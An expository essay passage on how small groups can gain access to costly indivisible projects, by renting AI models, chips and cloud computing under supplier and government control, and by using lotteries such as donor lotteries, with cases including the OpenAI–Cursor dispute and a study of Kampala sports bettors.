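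These percentages depend on the ranges the parameters were drawn from, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew the feedback of AI quality on itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing progress, and therefore divergence, by assumption. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, more than half converged and only 82 produced a hundredfold gap. The result therefore depends mainly on whether AI progress feeds on itself faster than it leaks to rivals, which is an assumption of the simulations and can't be settled by them.

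The model also leaves out much that could help a follower. Its equations are linear, so imitation doesn't get proportionally easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though perhaps at a very large gap. In the main version, AI replaces human labour perfectly, and the model doesn't explicitly include trade between the blocs.

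Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy restricted the leader's access to computing power and slowed its construction of new hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the extreme cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6% of those with it. Acting earlier generally worked better, and a weak policy at the start could be more effective than a strong one later. But a follower can impose such restrictions only if it controls supply chains that the leader needs, and a small country or company seldom does.

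## Renting access to a project one cannot build

The owner of an indivisible project can often sell its output in small amounts, which lets a small group use the project without building it. Few people could afford to start an airline, for example, but most can buy a ticket because the airline recovers the cost of its aircraft from thousands of passengers.

How much renting helps a smaller group depends on the fee. In the earlier example, the groups hold 60, 35 and 5 units, and a project that requires 10 units doubles the yield of every unit a group has left. Suppose the largest group rents its project to the smallest, and serving this extra user takes no additional resources. The smallest group's 5 units then yield 10 units of influence instead of 5, and it pays some of the 10 to the owner.

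| Fee, as a share of the smallest group's output | Its influence after the fee | Its share of all influence |
|---|---|---|
| No rental | 5 | 3.2% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% |
| 40% | 6 | 3.8% |
| 20% | 8 | 5.0% |
| 0% | 10 | 6.3% |

The smallest group gains influence at any fee below 50%, but it keeps its original 5% share only if the fee is 20% or less. At 50%, its share is slightly lower than if it had never rented, because the owner has gained the fee.

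The middle group has also built the project and could offer the same service. Two owners who can serve another customer at no cost have reason to undercut each other until the fee is close to zero. The smallest group would then have more than its original share, because it has paid none of the fixed cost. With no competitor, a single owner could charge almost 50%. Real services have running costs and limited capacity, so even competing owners must charge something.

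### Renting computers

In 2006, Amazon began renting out computers in its data centres for ten cents an hour. A customer could pay $100 to use 1,000 of them for one hour, the same price as using one for 1,000 hours. This is the basis of *cloud computing*, in which customers use a provider's machines over the internet.

Providers can share machines among customers who need them at different times. Suppose 100 customers each need one computer 5% of the time, at random. They would need 100 computers if each bought its own, but a provider with ten could serve everyone about 99% of the time. Renting can therefore be cheaper than owning for occasional users, though it costs more for a developer that keeps its chips busy all year.

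AI developers rent on a much larger scale. Reflection, a start-up that builds open AI models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 for chips in its Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The full term would cost about $6.3 billion, but after the first three months either company can leave on 90 days' notice. This protects Reflection if its money runs out or prices fall, but it also lets SpaceX take back the chips long before Reflection could build its own data centre.

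### Chip designers without plants

A *fabless* company designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. The largest one, Nvidia, had revenue of about $130 billion in the year to January 2025. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, had revenue of about $90 billion in 2024 and earned about half as much profit as Nvidia. Nvidia became larger than the company whose factories it rents because few others could match its designs and software.

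Huawei also relied on TSMC to make the chips it designed, and was one of TSMC's largest customers in 2019. In 2020, the United States restricted the sale to Huawei of chips made with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, though part of the drop came from selling its cheaper phone brand. It did not release another phone with an advanced new processor until 2023, when SMIC made the chip in China.

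### Sharing a wafer

A company that wants only a hundred chips also faces the cost of *masks*, the patterned plates through which a foundry prints each layer of a chip. A set of masks costs the same whether it prints one wafer or thousands. On a *shared wafer*, several customers put their designs on one set of masks and split the cost.

Efabless, an American company, sold places on shared wafers for $9,750 each. Each customer got about 10 square millimetres for a design and received 100 finished chips, made with a 130 nm process. If 40 customers shared a run, they paid $390,000 in total. The table assumes that a run costs this much regardless of how many designs are on it.

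| Designs sharing the run | Cost per customer | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $390,000 | $3,900 |
| 10 | $39,000 | $390 |
| 40 | $9,750 | $97.50 |

Sharing lowers the minimum cost of a working chip by a factor of 40, but $97.50 per chip is still far too much for use in a washing machine. If a customer could instead order its own masks for $300,000 and then pay $5 a chip, ordering alone would save money for orders above about 3,200 chips. Shared wafers therefore suit research and trial designs, while a company that sells chips in large numbers still has to pay for its own masks.

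A project called Tiny Tapeout divided the cost again by combining more than a hundred small designs on one chip. Each buyer received a chip with everyone's designs on it and switched on their own design. In March 2025, Efabless ran out of money and closed while some of these designs were still in production. Tiny Tapeout later found other suppliers.

### AI models through an interface

AI developers sell access to a model through an interface, usually called an API. The customer's software sends a question to the developer's computers, which return an answer, and the customer pays by the amount of text. The model's parameters stay on the developer's machines.

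A customer who rents access to an AI model can buy as little as one answer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British government tests in which AI models attacked a simulated company network. One full attempt cost about £65, using a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

### What the renter does without

Customers of all these services get output, which is often all they need to make a profit. The owner also decides whom to serve, uses new products first, learns how the process works, and needs no one else's permission to continue.

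Control over whom a plant serves matters more for influence than for profit. Nvidia can't make TSMC turn away AMD, but it can still earn a great deal if its own designs are better. A government that wants to stop a rival from building weapons or training AI models gains much more from the power to deny that rival access. It can have this power without owning the plant. The United States could stop TSMC from serving Huawei because TSMC relied on American technology.

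Early access can matter. A software company that gets a new AI model three months late loses some sales. If the developer uses those months to improve its next model, its lead may grow, and selling the old model to everyone afterwards doesn't reverse that gain. Large customers can sometimes pay for early access, as Apple did with TSMC's 3 nm process in 2023.

Nvidia can profit from the chips TSMC makes for it without knowing how TSMC raises its yields, but it would need that knowledge if it had to build its own plant. A renter's ignorance of the process therefore does little harm while the service continues, but it makes the renter more dependent on the owner. Customers of an AI model can learn more than a foundry's customers can, through distillation (training their own model on its outputs), though developers usually forbid this in their terms of service.

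A company can protect its profits against a loss of access by keeping a second supplier. A state has more to fear, because it may lose access during a crisis, when it most needs the service. The owner can also demand concessions in return for continued access. For example, the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technological cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

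### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that uses models from several AI developers. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. SpaceX develops the Grok models, so Cursor, an OpenAI customer, now belonged to one of OpenAI's rivals.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, and to give it no new models before then. OpenAI said it was cancelling because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before and it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

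The contract therefore gave Cursor 76 days to adapt but no right to continued access. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said he had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

The likely damage to Cursor was small. Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, programmers could also have used their own OpenAI accounts inside Cursor or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

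OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without giving an end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement covers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, the most capable. It also adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company published the financial terms.

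OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies, but money may have mattered too. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. SpaceX already rents them to Anthropic, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. If these guesses are right, Cursor kept its access partly because its new owner had something to offer in return. A small company with nothing OpenAI wanted might have had to rely on its 76 days.

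### When governments decide who may rent

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would also have capped how much computing power most other countries could import, with preferential terms for 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

A company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country and use it over the internet, since American export controls have not traditionally covered remote access to software services. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend these controls to remote use of controlled technology. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling, weak enforcement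 and better algorithms have already weakened the controls on chips, and suggests adding controls on access to models.

The United States used such a control on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein notes that the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and doubts that remote use counts as an export under the existing rules.

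David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make it work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too.

On 26 June, the government exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Their contracts had not protected them, because Anthropic had no choice. Buying access from different cloud companies did not help either, because all of them lost the same models at once.

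An owner can also sell most of a service and withhold the rest. OpenAI has restricted the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a few testers. An ordinary software company loses little by this, but a government that wants to find flaws in its own networks before an enemy does may lack the part it most needs, however much it is willing to pay. OpenAI has a good reason for the restriction, because the same functions would help attackers, but those left out remain just as dependent on OpenAI.

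### What a middle-sized state can build

*Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 draft paper by Woodward and Rogoyski at the University of Surrey, starts from the June order. They ask what a country without a frontier AI developer can do to protect itself. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the 50 highest-ranked general models all come from those two countries.

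A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which the paper treats as the usual unit for frontier training in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A state would have to keep increasing this spending every year and find researchers with experience that money alone doesn't buy. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore conclude that most states must rent frontier models, but can build several other things for far less:

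| What the state wants | Build or rent | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the frontier | Rent | Billions of dollars to build, rising every year |
| Computers to run existing models for government and essential services | Build | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open-weight model adapted to the national language or a particular field | Build | Less than $10 million per model |
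| Tests of what models can do, and people who can run them | Build | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Build | Modest |

Britain, for example, has strong AI researchers but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns DeepMind. It has committed £2 billion to increasing its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier training cluster uses. Britain still depends on American companies for the best models, and its users lost access to Fable in June like everyone else.

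Even the largest national AI programmes depend on other countries. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it uses American chips under conditions set by the United States. About 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have at least one foreign partner. A country that builds a data centre to avoid American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. It is still somewhat better off, because installed chips are harder to withdraw than a cloud service.

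The paper proposes that a state keep copies of open-weight models on its own computers in case it loses access. Running these models also requires a minimum amount of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so the model has to be spread over many chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64. If each chip and its share of the equipment costs $50,000, the smallest recommended system costs $3.2 million. A medium-sized company could afford that, but serving a whole country would take many more chips.

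A state should also download the models before it needs them. In July 2026, the American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Neither measure would erase copies a state already held, but those copies would gradually become outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski think such copies would be enough for much routine defensive work, such as reviewing code or sorting security alerts, but not enough to match attackers with newer models.

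The paper makes a strong case that few states can afford to build frontier AI. Its case that rented access is unreliable is weaker because, as the authors acknowledge, it depends heavily on one interruption of less than three weeks. They reply that governments tend to reuse powers they have used once, and that even a restriction that eventually fails could do serious harm if it lasted for months while AI was improving quickly.

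### How close renting comes to owning

Owners have strong reasons to keep serving their customers. American AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and a supplier that cuts customers off loses business to competitors. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the June order drove European and Asian customers towards less erratic sources, including Chinese open-weight models that no country can suddenly ban. The two interruptions of 2026 ended quickly or never took effect.

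Most countries have relied on foreign navigation satellites for decades and saved the cost of building their own. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Since the American signal was free, much of that money bought assurance that the United States could not cut them off. Countries without their own systems can now use several, so they depend less on any one owner than they did when GPS had no rivals.

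A second supplier protects a customer only if the same event is unlikely to stop both. If each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of cutting a customer off in a given year, the customer has a 0.25% chance of losing both. If both suppliers are American and there is also a 2% chance that the American government stops all foreign sales, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.2%. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and an open-weight model in reserve.

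A renter can also make itself hard to cut off by owning something that others need. The Netherlands has no frontier AI developer, but ASML makes every EUV machine that leading chip plants use. Nvidia has no chip plants, but few companies could replace it as a customer of TSMC. A renter without such leverage may still get good terms while suppliers compete for its money, and its profits may be close to an owner's. But it has much less protection if the suppliers or their governments decide not to sell.

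Small groups have other routes to a large project, such as buying shares in its owner or pooling their money to build one together.

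## Lotteries and expected influence

Ten groups that each hold a tenth of what a project costs could build it together, but they would have to agree on how to run it and what to use it for. Lotteries of the kind Christiano suggested avoid this, because one randomly drawn winner controls all the stakes. If such lotteries work, the last premise in the case for a barrier is false, because a small group can regain an equal expected share by entering one.

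### A threshold and a fixed cost

A lottery fully offsets the disadvantage that a pure threshold creates for small groups, on average. Suppose a group's influence equals its holding if it has at least 10 units, and is zero otherwise. Ten groups with 1 unit each then have no influence. If they pool their units and draw lots for the pool, the winner has 10 units of influence, so each group's expected influence before the draw is 10 × 1/10 = 1 unit. This is the same influence per unit held as a rival with 100 units gets.

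A fixed cost is harder to overcome with a lottery. Suppose influence is r − 5 for any holding r of at least 5, and zero below that. A one-in-ten chance of 10 units is then worth only 5 × 1/10 = 0.5, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 units is worth 95 × 1/100 = 0.95, the same as the rival gets per unit.

In the table's hypothetical case, the rival holds 100 units of resources and a hundred small groups hold 1 unit each, so each small group has 0.5% of the total.

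| Groups in each draw | Chance of winning | Winner's influence | Expected influence | Expected share of all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draw | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.34% |
| 50 | 2% | 45 | 0.9 | 0.49% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 0.95 | 0.5% |

Ten winners with 10 units each spend a total of 50 units on fixed costs, while a single winner with 100 units spends only 5. A small group therefore has to gamble for the rival's full size to restore its expected share. A university laboratory with $5 million would have to win at odds of one in ten thousand to match OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

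### The concave envelope

A lottery is *fair* if its average payout equals the stake. A group with r units can use a fair lottery to hold x with probability p and y otherwise, as long as the average is still r. The most influence it can expect is

Î(r) = max [pI(x) + (1 − p)I(y)], where px + (1 − p)y = r

Î is the *concave envelope* of I, which has the shape of a string pulled tight over the influence curve. Gambling helps the group only where the string runs straight above the curve, and there the group does best by gambling between the two ends of that straight stretch.

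In the earlier example with holdings of 60, 35 and 5, a project uses 10 units and doubles the yield of each remaining unit. If 60 is the largest holding anyone can win, the string is straight from zero to 60.

| Holding | Influence without gambling | Expected influence with the best fair lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 35 | 50 | 58.3 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 |

With a fair lottery, the smallest group can expect 1.67 units of influence for each unit it holds, the same as the largest group gets. Whatever the shape of the influence curve, a smaller group can expect at least as much influence per unit as a larger rival. A group with r units can stake them for an r/R chance of holding R, the rival's size, so it can copy the rival proportionally, but only on average.

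Sometimes a group can do even better. Suppose the project can use at most 40 units, including its cost, and each unit beyond that yields only 1 unit of influence. A holding of 40 then gives 60 units of influence, or 1.5 per unit held, and a holding of 60 gives 80, or 1.33 per unit held. The group with 5 should gamble for 40 and no more. Its expected influence is 7.5 units, which is more per unit held than its largest rival gets.

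If the first few units of a holding are unusually valuable, perhaps because they keep people fed, the range over which a lottery helps starts above zero. The group should keep those units and stake only the rest.

### Finding a fair bet

Someone has to take the other side of the bet. In the example, the group with 5 units could bet everything against the group with 35. With fair odds, it would have a one-in-eight chance of ending up with all 40 units. The winner would then have 60 units of influence, compared with the largest group's 100.

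| Group | Share of influence without the bet | Expected share with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| 35 | 32.3% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4.7% |

Both bettors gain because the winner pays for one project and spreads its cost over a larger holding. The smallest group still falls short of 5%, since even the winner is smaller than the group with 60.

A bet against the largest group would raise the smallest group's expected share to 5.3%. The largest group would gain a little expected influence, but its expected share would fall from 64.5% to 63.5%, so it will refuse if it cares about its share. Small groups therefore have to find one another, and they need a great many entrants to match a very large rival.

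The winner must also be able to use the prize as well as the rival uses its own holding, but it can't immediately buy experienced staff or a working process. Rapidus, for example, has needed years to prepare for production despite public funding and IBM's help. If the winner of the 100 units achieved only 80% of what the rival does, each entrant's expected influence would fall from 0.95 to 0.76.

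### When the odds are slightly unfair

Suppose a group with 1 unit wants 10 and can find only even-money bets that it wins 49% of the time. If it bets 1 unit at a time until it has 10 or nothing, its chance of success is

(s − 1)/(s¹⁰ − 1), where s = 0.51/0.49

This comes to 8.3%, compared with 10% at fair odds.

The group does better if it plays boldly, staking everything it has or, when less is enough, only what it needs to reach the target. If it keeps winning, it goes from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. At 8 it stakes only 2, so a loss leaves it with 6 and another chance.

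| Target | Fair odds | One unit at a time, winning 49% | Bold play, winning 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08% | 0.87% |

Each bet costs the group an average of 2% of its stake, so its expected loss depends on the total it stakes. A group that bets one unit at a time until it reaches 10 units or loses everything stakes 8.5 units on average, while a group that plays boldly stakes 3.6. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no other strategy beats bold play when the odds of an even-money bet are against the player. A single ticket that pays 10 units would give the group a better chance, 9.8%, if its seller also kept 2%.

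The advice reverses when the odds favor the group. A group that wins 51% of its bets reaches 10 units 11.9% of the time with one-unit bets and 10.8% of the time with bold play. A group with a good investment should therefore let it grow instead of gambling, though it may not have time if a rival's lead is growing quickly.

### Averaging over many participants

Indivisible goods cause little trouble in most economic models, even without lotteries to allocate them. Suppose 1,000 households each buy one car or none. They can average half a car each by buying 500 in total. If the ideal total were 500.5, they would miss it by half a car, or 1/2,000 of a car per household.

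The *Shapley–Folkman theorem* generalises this. Suppose each participant chooses among bundles of D different goods, and some bundles are missing because certain goods come only in whole units. Any total the participants could reach if the gaps were filled, so that half a car was allowed, can be reached with at most D of them using a bundle that doesn't really exist. With a thousand households and three goods, at least 997 can keep to real bundles. Moving the rest to real bundles introduces an error that depends on the number of goods and the size of the gaps, but doesn't grow with the number of participants.

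Ross Starr published the theorem in 1969 and used it to show that a large economy with such gaps has prices at which supply and demand nearly match. The mismatch per person shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows.

The result requires each gap to be small relative to the whole, which isn't true for a small group. A project that costs 10 units costs ten times what a group with 1 unit owns. The averaging also applies only to totals, not to each group. If a hundred such groups can trade and lend freely, they may build ten projects, as many as if projects were divisible, but some groups will control a project and others won't. A lottery extends the averaging to a single group by giving it a one-in-ten chance of owning a project.

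The largest projects are too few to average out, even across the whole world. When only five developers are at the frontier of computing power, one more or one fewer makes a large difference.

### Donor lotteries

Some charitable donors already use lotteries to overcome a fixed cost. According to *Donor lotteries*, the researcher Carl Shulman first explicitly described the donor lottery in 2016, and he and Christiano ran the first one in early 2017. Shulman's proposal, *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016), starts from the research needed to find a good charity, since a $1,000 donation can't justify 1,000 hours of it.

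*Donor lotteries* gives the example of a donor who swaps $1,000 for a 1% chance of directing $100,000. The donor does the research only after winning, which cuts its expected cost by a factor of 100. If the research takes $2,000 worth of time and makes each dollar do 50% more good, it is a waste for a $1,000 donation but adds the equivalent of $50,000 to a $100,000 one. A donor who enters the lottery can therefore expect to gain the equivalent of $500 for $20 worth of research time.

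Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective giving, runs the *Donor Lottery*, in which each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to their donation. The winner recommends grants with help from the organisation's advisers, so the prize is influence over charitable money rather than money to spend freely. Past winners have advised on pots of up to $2 million.

Shulman put the best size for a donor at somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million, and did not think donors should gamble up to the size of the largest foundations. A foundation with billions has already funded many of the best opportunities it knows of, and a controversial grant can damage all its other work. The straight segment of the concave envelope therefore meets the curve well below the largest rival's size. He also suggested gambling in stages. Someone with $1,000 could first try for $100,000 and, if they won,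 investigate whether a larger lottery was worthwhile.

Donor lotteries are an easy case because the entrants want broadly similar things, can afford to lose the money, and face no rival trying to stop them. Donor lotteries show that people will use a lottery to avoid each doing the same fixed amount of work, but that work takes one person only a few weeks.

### Sports bettors in Kampala

People who need a lump sum sometimes gamble at poor odds. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued in 1948 that a rational person might accept a bet that loses money on average if a large gain was worth disproportionately more than a small one. Yew-Kwang Ng connected this to indivisible purchases in 1965. In *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs*, Herskowitz (2021) tested the idea on 1,708 men in Kampala, Uganda, who regularly bet on football.

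The men were aged 18 to 40, worked for themselves and typically earned about $30 a week. They spent an average of 12% of their income on betting. A typical ticket cost $0.35 and paid $55 if seven or eight predictions all came true. Herskowitz estimated the chance of this at 0.35%, so the ticket's expected payout was $0.19, or 55% of its price.

When asked why they bet, 79% said mainly for money and 15% for fun. Most could name a large purchase they wanted to make, such as furniture, tools or a motorcycle. About a quarter of those asked said betting was a likely way to pay for it, roughly as many as named any kind of credit. Saving was difficult because more than half feared theft at home. Moneylenders charged about 50% interest on a six-month loan.

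Herskowitz followed 957 of the men for two months and interviewed the other 751 once. The study included three experiments. Interviewers measured demand for betting by offering each man a choice between cash and prefilled betting tickets.

- Interviewers gave randomly chosen men a wooden savings box, nailed shut with a slit for coins. A month later, demand for betting was 0.18 standard deviations lower among these men than among the others. The effect came from men who had no such box before. The amounts the men said they spent on betting hardly changed, so most of the evidence comes from the choice between tickets and cash.

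- Interviewers reminded some men of the purchase they wanted before offering the tickets. This made them 6.7 percentage points more likely to take as many tickets as they could. Among men who found it hard to save, the increase was about 11 points.

- Some men worked out a weekly budget before the offer. Those who discovered that they could save more than they had thought became about 27 percentage points less likely to take the maximum.

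If these men had bet only for fun, learning that they had more money to spare should have made them bet more. Winners also tended to spend their winnings on large items. When a man who found it hard to save won a week's income, his chance of making a purchase at least that large that week rose by 7 percentage points.

The experiments don't show how much of the betting comes from a need for lump sums. Addiction, enjoyment and misjudged odds probably matter too. The study also relies partly on what men remembered spending, and its sample of self-employed bettors doesn't represent young men in general.

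Still, the results fit the theory that an indivisible purchase makes gambling attractive. They also show how expensive gambling can be, since the bettor loses 45% of each stake on average. Betting companies in Uganda also often cap payouts at about $2,000. Saving would be far better if he could do it safely. So would affordable credit, which might have let the Bangladeshi households below the asset threshold buy a cart. For larger groups too, a lottery is a last resort after saving, borrowing and pooling.

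### Objections to gambling for influence

In a draw among a hundred groups, 99 end up with nothing. An equal expected share does little to help a family that has lost its savings or a country that has lost its defence budget. A group can reduce this danger by staking only part of what it has. If the group with 5 units keeps 1 and stakes 4 on a one-in-fifteen chance of 60, its expected influence is 7.7, compared with 8.3 if it stakes everything and 5 if it doesn't gamble. It gives up about a fifth of the expected gain but still has 1 unit if it loses.

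Losing is also hard to explain. *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* gives the example of a donor who tells a friend about swapping $10,000 for a 1% chance of directing $1 million. The friend may conclude that the donor has gambled away the year's donation. A government that lost public money this way would have to explain the loss to voters, so it might not dare to try even if it accepted the expected-value argument.

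Expected influence is also the wrong measure for anyone who prefers a modest amount for certain to a small chance of a large amount. Suppose a group values influence by its square root, so that four times the influence is only twice as good. For the group with 5 units, keeping them is worth 2.2, while a one-in-twelve chance of 100 is worth only 0.8. The group should refuse the bet, even though it would raise its expected influence by two-thirds.

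Christiano's argument is aimed at people who want as much of the distant future as possible to go well. They may care little about this kind of risk, because if one galaxy full of happy people is good, a second may add just as much value. Most people have more limited wishes, such as safety, a decent income and some say over their own lives, and a 1% chance of ruling a hundred times as many people would not make up for losing these. They may not need an equal share of influence, as long as whoever has more leaves them enough. If they can't count on that, neither a small share of influence nor a chance at a large one protects them well.

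Shared values reduce the risk. If a hundred entrants all want the same thing, the whole pool goes to it whoever wins. When the entrants disagree, each bears the full risk that someone with other aims will win.

A lottery works only if the losers and outsiders don't interfere with the winner. If there were an even chance that someone would take the prize, a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 units would be worth 0.475 instead of 0.95. Donors avoid this problem by paying into a fund before the draw. Countries have no court that could make the losers pay, and they can't put land or the loyalty of their citizens into a fund. The largest rival also has reason to interfere, since a successful draw reduces its share. It might outlaw the lottery, attack the winner, or raise a relative threshold by spending more just as the winner reached it.

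Even a peaceful lottery replaces many small groups with one large one. A comment on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* accepts that entering makes sense for an individual donor but doubts that encouraging small donors to enter would improve how the money is spent. A hundred donors may know of a hundred different charities, and their mistakes partly cancel out. The loss is greater with political influence, because small groups also act as checks on one another. If returns keep increasing with size, each group does best by entering a lottery for everything, which leaves one group owning it all.

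But refusing to gamble doesn't always preserve that variety. With the fixed cost of 5, a hundred groups with 1 unit each have no influence, and the rival with 100 has all of it. If the groups stake their units in a single draw, the winner and the rival each have half the influence. Two powers with different aims can restrain each other to some extent, though not as well as a hundred groups could if each had influence.
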